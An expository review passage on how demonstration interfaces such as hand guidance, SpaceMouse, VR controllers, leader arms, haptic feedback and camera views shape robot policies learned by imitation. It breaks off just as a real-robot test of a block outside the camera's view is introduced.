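# How the Interface Used to Collect Human Demonstrations Shapes Learned Agent Behaviour

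## How an interface enters the data and then the policy

Imitation learning trains a machine on recorded examples of people doing a task. Each recorded attempt is a demonstration, and the person who gives it is the demonstrator. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, robots learned this way to spread sauce on a pizza and to open capped bottles. Language agents, which are language models that issue commands to tools, a browser or a computer, can also learn from recordings of people at work.

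Demonstrators almost always work through equipment. In teleoperation, an operator drives a robot with a joystick or a virtual-reality controller and often watches through a headset or a screen. Someone demonstrating a task on a website works in a browser while software logs the clicks. The demonstration interface is everything between the person and the recorded data: the display, the control device, the available commands, the delays and the recording software. Even kinesthetic teaching, in which the demonstrator moves a robot arm by hand, has an interface, because the recorder stores only a series of poses that somebody must later turn into commands.

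### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. An observation might be a screenshot, or a camera image plus a robot arm's joint angles. The action space is the set of actions the policy can output, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one attempt.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It cuts the trajectories into pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$ and treats them as an ordinary supervised learning problem, adjusting the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

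$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ after observation $o$. The loss falls as the recorded actions become more probable. A simpler kind of policy outputs one action, and training minimises the squared difference between that action and the recorded one. Neither loss depends on why the operator moved, so if the operator stopped because the video froze, the stop is a training target like any other recorded action.

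Supervised learning usually assumes that the inputs at test time resemble those in training. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions influence its later inputs, so errors compound. They derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the task's length. For example, suppose a policy has a one in a thousand chance of a mistake at each step, and its first mistake takes it somewhere no demonstrator went, where it does nothing useful for the rest of the attempt. It would waste about 5 steps on average in a 100-step attempt and about 19 in a 200-step attempt.

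Robots can do much worse than that. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some tasks with continuous actions, such as positions or forces, any smooth, deterministic imitator will make larger errors in execution than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even when the expert is simple and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. For discrete actions, such as the tokens a language model emits, the growth is at most polynomial. Under the log loss above, it can disappear in some settings, a result the paper credits to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). So the theory doesn't justify assuming that a finding about accumulated error in a robot arm also applies to a browser agent.

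Some current robot policies predict a short run of future actions, called an action chunk, from a single observation, and execute some or all of it before taking a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that chunks raised average success on 90 simulated manipulation tasks from 68.9% to 89.2%. Part of its explanation is that a chunk relies on an earlier observation, from before errors had piled up. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without the policy's feedback. This is roughly the case for an arm whose low-level controller tracks position commands.

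The other technique is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the observation, until an action or a chunk of actions remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the policy can represent several distinct ways to proceed.

### The interface as a transformation of intended behaviour

Demonstrators have no direct access to the robot's action space. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, start from this fact and write the person's own policy as $\pi_{\mathcal H}$, which reaches the dataset only after it has passed through a "modality modifier" $\phi_x$:

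$$(s,a)\sim \phi_x\big(\pi_{\mathcal H}(s),\rho\big)$$

The symbol $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $\rho$ describes how that state changes after an action, and $x$ labels the interface in use. The paper's example is a joystick, which makes straight lines easy. A person who would naturally reach in a curve may record a few straight segments, and behavioural cloning will fit those segments. More demonstrations from the same joystick give a better copy of the transformed behaviour but do not recover the original curve.

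One function covers a lot of ground here, and for design work it helps to take it apart. A looser version, in different notation, is

$$(o_t,a_t)=R\big(s_t,\;C(\pi_{\mathcal H}(V(s_{t-d})))\big)$$

At time $t$, the person responds to a view $V$ of the situation as it was $d$ seconds earlier. The controls $C$ turn the response into a command, and the recorder $R$ saves an observation and an action. The interface acts through $V$, $d$, $C$ and $R$. Real systems have delays in several places, so a single $d$ is a simplification.

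$V$ is what the demonstrator sees. A camera angle may hide the far side of a cup. A demonstrator standing in the room may also see an object that no camera records. This creates an observation mismatch, in which the demonstrator acts on information that the policy does not receive.

$C$ is what the demonstrator can do. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer team at the robot maker AgiBot, reports times for a task in which a robot picks an item off the floor and puts it on a table behind itself. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the hand controllers had to drive every body part, and 16.7 seconds when a headset drove the base and head and software positioned the waist. In the slower recordings, the robot moves largely one body part at a time, with pauses to switch between them, and a policy trained on those recordings learns to pick things up that way.

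The delay $d$ determines how soon the demonstrator can react. If the video lags, the demonstrator notices an overshoot late, waits for the picture to catch up and then corrects. The grasp still succeeds, so the recording passes a check for success and goes into the training set, including the overshoot, the wait and the correction.

$R$ is what the software records. For instance, if the joint sensors on two robots have different zero points, the same recorded numbers describe different postures.

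Some of these traces survive training better than others. In the Maniformer experiments, policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk (abrupt change in acceleration). With detours in 80% of the data, execution slowed by 29%. These figures come from one company's robots and one base model, $\pi_{0.5}$, but the pattern is plausible because fitting many demonstrations tends to smooth out jitter that differs between recordings, whereas the policy learns a recurring detour as part of the route.

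### The demonstrator's interface and the agent's interface

The trained agent also has an interface, made up of the observations it receives and the action space it acts in. This interface can differ from the demonstrator's, and either one can introduce errors, such as wrong sensor zero points. Maniformer shifted the joint readings in 75 of 100 training demonstrations and still got 66.7% success on the precise part of a test-tube task, about the same as with clean data (63.3%). When the robot running the trained policy was miscalibrated instead, all 30 trials failed.

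Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, deliberately separated the operator's display from the policy's input. Eighteen novices steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand in its real shape, six saw only coloured markers at its joints and fingertips, and six saw the same markers with just the thumb and index finger in colour. The camera supplying the policy's input recorded the ordinary hand in every case. The team then trained two kinds of policy on samples of 100 demonstrations from each group, one using a 3D scan of the scene plus the arm and hand readings, the other using the marker positions and two points on the mug. The thumb-and-index demonstrations produced the weakest of the three novice-trained policies when the input included the scan, at 46.3% success within 400 steps, but the strongest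 when it included the markers, at 57.3%.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. The lead at 400 steps was one percentage point (it was 14 points at 200 steps), each group had six people, and the two kinds of policy differ in architecture as well as input. On a physical robot, with ten trials per policy, the scan-based ranking came out the other way, with seven successes for the thumb-and-index data against five and six for the others. But those policies were trained on every successful demonstration, and the thumb-and-index group had supplied the most. I would still draw a modest conclusion from the study, which is that judging a demonstration interface requires specifying the interface the agent will have.

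One way to keep data collection and deployment consistent is to use the same system for both. In *Nautilus* (2026), a software framework for robot learning, the system that records demonstrations also runs the finished policy, with a policy server supplying the actions instead of the operator. This keeps the cameras and controllers the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator relied on those cameras.

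### Action consistency and state diversity

Comparing interfaces without training a policy on each one requires a measure of data quality. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines a good dataset as one whose trained policy stays close to the states in the demonstrations, and looks for properties of the data that predict this. One candidate is action consistency, which is high when demonstrators do much the same thing in the same situation. Formally, this means that the entropy, or spread, of the demonstrator's action distribution is low on average over the states in the data. Another is state diversity, which is how wide a range of situations the demonstrations cover.

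Li and colleagues estimate consistency through its opposite, action variance:

$$\mathrm{ActionVariance}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\Big(a-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(\hat s,\hat a)\in NN(s,D,K)}\hat a\Big)^2$$

Action variance is the mean, over all recorded pairs $(s, a)$, of the squared difference between $a$ and the average action at the $K$ recorded states nearest to $s$. The same calculation with states in place of actions measures diversity. The original version by Belkhale and colleagues groups all states within a fixed distance instead of taking the nearest $K$. "Nearest" here refers only to the robot's own pose, so two moments with the arm in the same place and the mug in different places count as neighbours, and a sensible difference in action between them counts as inconsistency. Li and colleagues accept this because the starting states were alike for all the interfaces they compared.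 In their data, moving the arm by hand gave the lowest action variance on two of three tasks, while teleoperation covered more states.

The value of diversity in demonstrations depends on where it comes from. Belkhale and colleagues simulated a point that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and added random noise either to the physics or to the demonstrator's actions. They matched the two so that the demonstrations covered the same states. With ten demonstrations at the highest noise level, the policy trained on noisy physics succeeded in 100% of tests under mild noise, and the one trained on noisy actions in 88.3%. Demonstrations collected under noisy physics show how a competent demonstrator recovers. A shaky control device is closer to noisy actions, since it spreads out the states by corrupting the actions that the policy has to copy.

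Action variance can also be misleading. Belkhale and colleagues compared 100 demonstrations from more skilled people with 100 from less skilled people on a task in which a robot fits a square nut onto a peg. The action variance was almost identical (0.062 and 0.061), but the resulting policies had success rates of 36% and 2%. The less skilled group had used visibly different strategies, such as grasping different parts of the nut, and the researchers suspect that a measure taken one step at a time misses this.

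### Left or right around an obstacle

An invented example shows how different strategies can affect a policy. Twenty operators drive a wheeled robot past a pillar, ten on the left and ten on the right. At the moment they turn, the camera image is the same in all twenty recordings, but the recorded action is a sideways move of either −30 cm (left) or +30 cm (right). Both moves clear the pillar.

Now train a policy that outputs a single number $c$ and minimises squared error. Its average loss at this point is

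$$\tfrac12(c+30)^2+\tfrac12(c-30)^2=c^2+900$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. The policy drives straight into the pillar, an action that appears in none of the demonstrations. The action variance, with all twenty recordings as neighbours, is 900. Had everyone gone left it would be zero, and $c=-30$ would be a perfect fit.

A policy that models several modes (separate peaks of probability) can put half its probability near −30 and half near +30. It draws one of the two, and either is safe. In a diffusion policy, the starting noise determines which one it draws. Once the robot has moved off centre, its observations match only the half of the demonstrations that went to that side, so its later actions tend to stay there. An action chunk also helps by committing the robot to the first few steps of one route.

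Real tasks are usually more forgiving. The simulation by Belkhale and colleagues had this layout, with demonstrations on both sides of the obstacle, and a deterministic network trained on 1,000 of them still succeeded 97.7% of the time at the lowest noise level, presumably because exact ties are rare. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared single-output policies with flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 common benchmarks. With matched network architectures, the two did about equally well on most tasks, and the gaps appeared on tasks that required high precision. On one task where left and right were equally good, the flow policy's sampled actions all went to one side, and replacing its samples with their average lowered success only from 97% to 95%. Averaging two valid routes is a real hazard, but it does not explain why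 generative policies do well on today's benchmarks.

The interface can also remove the split between left and right before training starts. If the operators' camera hides the right side of the pillar, all twenty will probably go left. The action variance then drops to zero, and even the simplest policy gets past the pillar. But that policy has seen no examples of going right, which will matter when something blocks the left.

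## Choosing the control device

The control device turns a demonstrator's hand movements into robot movements. Most teams choose between guiding the arm by hand, a SpaceMouse, a virtual-reality (VR) controller, a leader arm, and filming the bare hand and converting the movement afterwards. Several studies have compared some of these on the same tasks, but few trained policies on the recordings. This matters because a device that people like can still produce poor training data.

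### From hand movement to robot movement

In kinesthetic teaching, the demonstrator moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the motors cancel the arm's weight. The recording contains poses but no commands, and the demonstrator's hands often block the camera, so teams usually reset the scene and have the robot replay the poses. The replay provides commands and unobstructed images, but it adds a second run to every demonstration.

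A SpaceMouse is a knob on a desk that senses pushes and twists along six axes. A VR controller is a handheld device whose position and orientation the VR system tracks. In the versions that Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) compared in *Static Is Not Enough*, the position commands are in essence

$$\Delta p_t = k\,u_t \;\;\text{(SpaceMouse)}\qquad\qquad \Delta p_t=\alpha\,(h_t-h_{t-1})\;\;\text{(VR controller)}$$

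Here $\Delta p_t$ is the gripper's movement in one control step, $u_t$ is how hard the operator is pushing the knob, $h_t$ is the position of the operator's hand, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are scaling factors. A steady push on the SpaceMouse moves the gripper at a steady speed until the operator lets go. With the VR controller, the gripper copies the hand's displacement, so flicking the hand makes the gripper flick too.

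This VR mapping is relative, so the robot responds only to changes in hand position. Many systems add a clutch, a button the operator releases to bring the hand back to a comfortable place and then presses again, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* warns that clutching leaves pauses in the recording. Under an absolute mapping, each hand position always corresponds to the same robot position, so the operator needs no clutch, but the operator's reach limits the robot's. The paper recommends absolute mapping for large continuous movements, and relative mapping for small workspaces or operators who often need to shift position.

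A leader arm has the same joint structure as the robot. The operator moves the leader by hand, and the robot, called the follower, copies its joint angles. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the fixed scale makes fine work harder and that a leader can drive only a follower built like itself. The second arm also nearly doubles the hardware, as Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DexDirect*. But the operator learns the follower's limits from the leader's joints, and the software records a real command at every step, so nobody has to replay the demonstration.

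Bare-hand recording needs no robot during the demonstration. For *Hand2Robot*, Akash, Nag and colleagues (2026) mounted an iPhone on a headband to film the demonstrator's hand in colour and depth. Their software reconstructs the finger joints, recognises which of six grasps the person is using, and works out where a two-jaw gripper should close. It then uses 3D scans of the room, the robot and the objects to render what the robot's cameras would have seen. Success depends heavily on the rule for converting a hand grasp into a gripper position. When the team replayed hand recordings on objects that the recogniser had never seen, 32 of 36 attempts succeeded with the six grasp-specific rules, compared with 16 and 15 with two simpler rules that treat every grasp alike.

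### One demonstrator, three devices, three tasks

Li and colleagues tested whether the device alone changes the learned policy. They compared kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse on the same seven-joint robot arm, using three tasks. Opening a drawer requires a precise grasp of the knob and then a straight pull. Flipping a glass takes the arm close to its joint limits. Pushing the pump of a sanitiser bottle requires a strong downward force.

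One person gave all 900 demonstrations used for training, 100 for each combination of device and task. This person had not used any of the devices before and practised equally with each. To keep conditions alike, they changed device after every ten demonstrations and started from marked positions. The team converted all recordings to one format, in which an action is a change in the gripper's pose plus a signal to open or close the gripper.

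The learner was the same throughout, a diffusion policy that received images from two cameras and the arm's joint readings, predicted 16 actions at a time and executed the first eight. The team used a preliminary test to pick the best of each policy's last five saved versions, then ran that version 20 times. Half of these runs began in situations like those in the demonstrations and half in new ones.

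Kinesthetic teaching produced the best policy for the drawer task, by a wide margin, and for the glass task, but it fell behind on the sanitiser task. The drawer and glass tasks were also the two in which it gave the lowest action variance. This consistency may arise because a demonstrator holding the arm can feel a joint reach its limit and learns the narrow range of movements that work. In the glass task, the hand-guided paths largely overlapped, whereas the paths spread out widely when participants in the separate user study used teleoperation.

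Using a single demonstrator keeps differences between people out of the comparison, but the ranking could partly reflect how well this person adapted to each device. With only 20 runs per policy, the comparison can detect only large differences between policies.

### Why the pressing command was lost

The sanitiser result has a mechanical explanation. During replay, the software computed each action as the difference between the recorded pose and the robot's present pose:

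$$a_t = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t$$

In free space, this moves the arm along the recorded path. In contact, the same difference also determines how hard the robot pushes, because the controller behaves like a spring stretched between the gripper and its target. If the spring has a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the pump resists with 20 newtons, the target must lie 4 cm beyond the gripper before the pump will move. The recording contains no such target because it contains only the positions that the demonstrator's hand reached, and the hand stopped at the bottom of the pump's stroke.

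An operator using a controller pushes further without thinking until the pump gives way, and the recorder saves that exaggerated command. Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in whiteboard wiping in *HapticWorld*. The eraser stops at the board, but the commanded position continues below the surface, going deeper the harder the operator presses.

Li and colleagues had no force sensor to recover the missing command. When a replay failed, they ran it again and added to each command a fraction of the distance by which the first replay had missed. The second replay did dispense sanitiser, but its commands were jerky. The hand-guided data for this task had high action variance, so the policy learned from successful but poor recordings. This problem did not show up in the user study, where the twelve participants rated hand guidance as favourably on the sanitiser task as on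 the others.

A force sensor on a hand-guided robot also registers the demonstrator's own push, which can make its readings unusable. Stepputtis, Bandari and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies*, in which eight people taught a pair of robot arms to fit a bracket onto four pegs. Hand guidance took 14 seconds per demonstration, compared with 44 for a SpaceMouse. It also produced smoother movements, and people rated its workload about half as high. But only the SpaceMouse recordings had usable force readings.

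With the bracket starting in varied positions, the policy trained on hand-guided data succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts. Policies trained on SpaceMouse data succeeded in 21 without the force readings and 27 with them. The cleaner movements made almost no difference, while the force readings helped moderately. These effects may differ in size for current policies, because the learner was a probabilistic model that tracks progress through the task, and plain behavioural cloning failed in all 30 attempts.

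### Mixing devices

Participants in Li and colleagues' user study were computer science or engineering students, half of whom called themselves experts in training robot policies. Participants needed less practice to feel confident with hand guidance than with teleoperation, and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, although they rated it the most physically demanding method. Most said they would use teleoperation to collect data on a large scale.

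A team can compromise by collecting a small share of the data by hand guidance and the rest with a VR controller. Li and colleagues tried this on the drawer and glass tasks, leaving out the sanitiser task because its hand-guided data were poor. The mixed datasets covered more states than those from any single device, and the best policies trained on them beat the single-device baselines by 20% on average.

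The comparison with hand guidance alone is much closer. On the glass task, the policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%), and the one trained on 100 hand-guided demonstrations succeeded in 14 of 20 (70%). A result of 14 successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. It would take roughly 1,250 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points.

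The mixture is still attractive because, even if it only matches hand guidance, the team gets an equally good policy with much less lifting and fewer replays. It probably works best when both devices lead people to do the task in broadly the same way. Mixing two different strategies could bring back the problem of the robot that averages left and right.

### What novices can do with each device

Akash and colleagues compared their bare-hand pipeline with a SpaceMouse and a Meta Quest 3 VR controller. They recruited three adults aged 28 to 85 who had never used either device. Each person practised with each interface for 15 minutes and then gave 20 demonstrations of putting a wooden cube in a bowl. The team fine-tuned one policy for each person and interface and ran each policy 30 times on a Spot robot. Policies trained on bare-hand recordings succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 45.6%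 for the SpaceMouse and 12.2% for the VR controller.

The gap is very large, and bare hands gave better results for every participant, but the experiment compares whole pipelines. In the hand recordings, software replaces the movement before the final approach with a straight path at constant speed and filters out jitter. The images come from a renderer, which also produced 80 further versions of the 20 demonstrations with changed lighting and camera positions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the clean-up, parts of which could also be applied to SpaceMouse data. All three participants also used the interfaces in the same order, with bare hands last, when they had already practised the task 40 times. Akash and colleagues acknowledge both points.

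Bare-hand conversion also has limits. The renderer handles only rigid objects without moving parts, which rules out cloth and drawers. Held objects stay fixed to the virtual gripper, so a grasp that would slip in reality looks successful in the data.

Kim and colleagues built a system in which the user guides a robot arm by a handle with one hand, while a webcam tracks the other hand and a robot hand copies its finger movements. Ten novices tried five tasks, including typing on a keyboard, wiping a whiteboard and pulling a block from a Jenga tower, and repeated each as many times as they could in two or three minutes. They produced 481 successful demonstrations this way, compared with 151 from steering the arm with a phone and 28 from steering it through a camera that tracked the wrist.

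Participants using camera tracking never succeeded at wiping or typing. They could not judge the depth of the robot hand relative to the board, and the delayed response made one key press register several times. Kim and colleagues balanced the order of the interfaces across participants, which makes their ranking more trustworthy than one from a fixed order. However, they trained a policy only on data from their own system and only to move a cube, which it did in 18 of 20 runs. The study is good evidence about how quickly novices can collect demonstrations, but it provides little evidence about which interface's demonstrations train better policies.

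### Joysticks, gestures and fast movements

Some studies check whether the robot can repeat what it recorded, but do not train it on the recordings. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Should We Teach Robots?* with eight people, a test board for robot manipulation, and three interfaces: hand guidance, a gamepad joystick, and free hand gestures tracked by an optical sensor. They replayed almost all of the 168 demonstrations at least three times.

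| Task | Hand guidance | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a peg in a bowl | 88.0% (17.4 s) | 99.2% (26.1 s) | 92.7% (38.2 s) |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83.0% (19.5 s) | 80.3% (39.2 s) | 72.2% (41.6 s) |
| Wrap a cable | 58.1% (24.0 s) | 53.1% (65.3 s) | 48.8% (74.8 s) |

The percentages are successful replays and the times are average demonstration lengths. The joystick did best on the peg task, which mostly involves moving down and gripping, with little wrist rotation. For the probe and cable tasks, joystick operators had to split each movement into separate translations and rotations, and their demonstrations took two to three times as long as hand-guided ones. Differences in replay success were small by comparison.

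Replay success is a useful check, since a recording that fails on replay is unlikely to be a good example. But it doesn't predict policy success very well, because a policy has to cope with new starting positions and its own errors, and it trains on all the demonstrations together. Pauses between single-axis movements also do no harm in a replay, but a policy would copy them.

The tasks described so far can be done slowly. Zhou and colleagues also tested two that must be done quickly, flipping an object in a pan and pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle without disturbing the bottle. Twenty-five people tried these and two ordinary tasks with a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. On the ordinary tasks, success rates did not differ significantly between the devices. In the pan task, 31.2% of attempts succeeded with the VR controller and none with the SpaceMouse. In the paper task, 50.9%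 succeeded with the VR controller and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse.

The difference between the two mappings explains the pan result. The flip needs a sudden turn of the wrist, which the VR controller passes on as a sharp acceleration and the SpaceMouse smooths into an even rotation. A team that tried to collect pan flips from these people with this SpaceMouse would have had no successful demonstrations to train on. But because the VR controller follows the hand so directly, some participants' movements pushed the robot to its speed limit and triggered a safety stop.

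Every participant used the VR controller first, so practice should have improved performance with the SpaceMouse and tiredness should have worsened it. The order is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the pan task. Zhou and colleagues did not record trajectories or train policies.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those from *Hand2Robot*, in which policies trained on SpaceMouse data did far better than those trained on VR data. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two devices in their participants' responses. The studies differ in their tasks, their outcome measures and the software between the controller and the robot, which sets the scaling, the filtering and how an operator resets the hand's reference position. Li and colleagues' participants complained about having to reset the reference position constantly during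 rotations, whereas most of Zhou and colleagues' participants called their VR interface intuitive. A general ranking of VR controllers against SpaceMice is probably not worth looking for, so a team should test the particular implementation it plans to use.

### Feeling contact

Operators lose the sense of touch when they control the arm remotely instead of guiding it by hand. Haptic feedback restores some of it through vibration or force on the operator's hand. In *Leveraging Haptic Feedback to Improve Data Quality and Quantity*, Cuan, Okamura and Khansari (2022) tested vibration, the cheaper option, with professional operators who used a mobile robot to open latched office doors. The VR controller vibrated more strongly as the contact force at the robot's wrist rose from 2 to 24 newtons. Each operator worked one day with the vibration and one without, in random order.

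Operators succeeded 9.5% more often with vibration. Policies trained on data collected with vibration did 11% better on average than policies trained on the same amount of data collected without it. Almost all of this gain came from left-hinged doors, which the operators, who were all right-handed, found harder. Performance improved by 24% on those doors, while the two policies scored 79% and 78% on right-hinged doors.

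The policies received only camera images, not the vibration or the force behind it, so the improvement must have come from how the operators moved. The study's weak point is its filtering. The team excluded three of the nine operators for not following instructions and then removed long or faulty episodes, which left about half of the remaining operators' data.

Later results are mostly similar. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that an operator assembling gears without feedback made 100 attempts in 75 minutes, 85 of them successful. With force feedback and a visual display of touch, 100 attempts took 65 minutes and 93 succeeded, which raised the rate from 68 to 86 successful demonstrations per hour. For *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same device, operator and task with force feedback on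 and off, and found that demonstrations were more consistent with it on.

In a simulated lifting task in *ACE-F* (2025), operators collected data about equally well with and without force feedback, but the policy trained on the force-feedback data did significantly better. The paper suggests that this was because the recorded actions were much more consistent. Operators could use the bump against the table as a signal to close the gripper, so they would tend to close it at the same point each time.

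In HapticWorld, a learned simulator, operators work through a leader arm that pushes back. This feedback made data collection 1.6 times as fast. Policies trained on the data succeeded in 54 of 60 real-world trials, compared with 19 of 60 for a vision-only pipeline. However, the vision-only policies also lacked torque readings as input, so the whole difference can't be attributed to what the operator felt.

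*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) is a counterexample. It used feedback to warn demonstrators when they moved in a way the robot could not, for instance too fast. Touch feedback alone made the demonstrations more feasible for the robot but also more variable, and the resulting policy did worse than policies learned from demonstrations given with visual feedback or with both kinds. A person who feels a buzz knows that something is wrong but not what to do instead, so people may correct in different directions. Force feedback from a real contact usually indicates a direction.

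Where force feedback is too expensive, a compliant controller on the robot, which gives way when the arm meets resistance, can remove some of the need for it. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that, in 30 trials per condition, experienced operators opened a door every time with compliant control and 83.3% of the time with stiff position control. The peak force on a representative attempt was 34.6 newtons with compliant control and 120.5 newtons with stiff control. Operators stacked blocks successfully every time with both kinds of control.

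### Fatigue and practice

Most of these studies observed people for minutes, but data collectors work all day. The Maniformer team at AgiBot measured how long people could work before reporting discomfort, in nine sessions per display. The average was 62 minutes with an ordinary screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a VR headset. The team left out two unusually short sessions each for the 3D screen and the headset, which would lower those averages to about 54 and 16 minutes.

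These figures concern the display, not the device in the operator's hand. A team can use VR controllers without anyone wearing the headset, as Zhou and colleagues did, using the headset only to track the controller. Cuan and colleagues' operators also held VR controllers while looking directly at the robot, and worked up to eight hours a day.

There are no comparable figures for kinesthetic teaching. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rated its physical demand at 3.23, against 2.72 for the phone and 2.62 for camera tracking, even though its overall workload was the lowest. The study used a light arm and tasks lasting two or three minutes. A heavier robot, or several hours of work, could easily change which interface has the lowest workload.

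Practice matters at least as much as comfort. The Maniformer team followed six operators for five to seven weeks. The operators started at about 180 to 400 successful items per hour of effective work and reached 790 to 1,030. A comparison after 15 minutes of practice is therefore a poor guide to how professional operators perform. Practice does not make all devices equal, however, since Li and colleagues' demonstrator had practised equally with each device and the resulting policies still differed.

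### Choosing by task, skill and shift

The choice should start with the task, because some tasks rule out certain devices. If the robot must press, wipe or insert with real force, the recording has to include the command that produced that force. A leader arm or a VR controller provides this, preferably with force feedback or a compliant controller. Hand guidance is a poor choice for such tasks unless the team can measure the contact force separately from the demonstrator's push. Fast, continuous movements need a device that copies the hand's motion, which excludes the SpaceMouse. For precise work with little force, on an arm that people can safely touch, hand guidance has the best supporting evidence. A joystick is good enough for simple picking from above.

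The argument for leader arms is based more on how they work than on experiments. None of the device comparisons in this section included a leader arm, so it remains an assumption that policies trained on leader-arm demonstrations succeed more often than those trained on demonstrations from a good VR controller.

Among the devices that the task allows, ease of use matters more when the operators are less skilled. People who will give 20 demonstrations and never return should guide the robot arm by hand, or handle the objects directly if a conversion pipeline can handle the task. Staff who will collect data for months can learn to use a controller, and poor performance in their first week should not rule it out.

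Light controllers with a screen or a direct view of the robot suit long shifts. If a task requires a headset, for example so the operator can look around, the operator should take a break before 20 minutes have passed. Hand guidance suits short blocks, and the mixed datasets of Li and colleagues suggest that a modest number of such demonstrations can be enough alongside a larger set from teleoperation.

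When two devices remain, running a pilot takes less effort than recovering from a wrong choice. The same operators can record perhaps 50 demonstrations with each device, alternating between them, and the team can train the same policy on both sets. Twenty test runs per policy will reveal a gap as large as that between success rates of 45% and 85%. If the pilot shows no clear gap, the team may as well choose the device with which its operators record more good demonstrations per shift.

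## Deciding what the demonstrator sees

When an operator acts on something the policy's cameras do not show, the recording contains a sensible action with no visible reason for it. Neither changing the control device nor collecting more demonstrations the same way reduces this observation mismatch.

### What a policy learns when a cue is missing

Let $u$ be a cue that the demonstrator has and the policy never receives, such as which side of a table a block is on. The demonstrator acts according to $\pi_E(a\mid o,u)$, but the policy can depend only on the observation $o$. Among all recorded moments with the same observation, action $a$ appears with frequency

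$$\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_u p(u\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid o,u)$$

which is the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over the hidden cue. The expected log loss of a policy $\pi$ at that observation is

$$-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o)=H(\bar\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\bar\pi)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\bar\pi$, so the best possible clone reproduces the average. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this policy averaging and the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

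Suppose the block is on the left or the right equally often, and the operator always reaches with the nearer arm. A policy that can't see the block gives each arm a probability of one half and is right 50% of the time. If the block is on the left in 70% of demonstrations and tests, a policy that can't see it but always picks the more likely arm is right 70% of the time. One that samples from the learned probabilities, as a diffusion policy does, is right only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time.

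More demonstrations give a better estimate of the 70/30 split but don't change either success rate. A large network can lower its training loss further by memorising coincidences, such as a shadow that was present when the block was on the left, but this won't help with a new block. In the earlier pillar example, a policy could sample either route because both were safe, whereas here only one arm is right.

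An agent that imitates an informed demonstrator may guess when a better option is available, because the demonstrator never shows what an uninformed agent should do. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. In a version with four doors, the first has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the other three, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the remaining two each carry a penalty of 2. A teacher who knows the good door opens it immediately, so the clone learns to open one of those three doors at random. It loses two thirds of a point on average, although entering the code, which no demonstration shows, would have earned it 1.

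Another of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, while the student sees only nearby cells. Suppose the corridor has 21 cells, the student starts in the middle and sees one cell ahead, and the teacher labels the correct move at each cell a randomly wandering student visits. The averaged policy moves left or right at random until it sees an end, and takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 on average.

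Weihs and colleagues also trained students in a two-dimensional version, varying how far the teacher and student could see. Students did nearly as well as their own range of vision allowed when the teacher saw equally far, but much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The largest gaps did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the gap only roughly predicts how poorly a student will do.

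### A block outside the camera's view

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports a test of the missing cue on a real robot. The Maniformer team put a block outside the robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and place it. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways, and the team ran 30 trials of the policy trained on each set of demonstrations.

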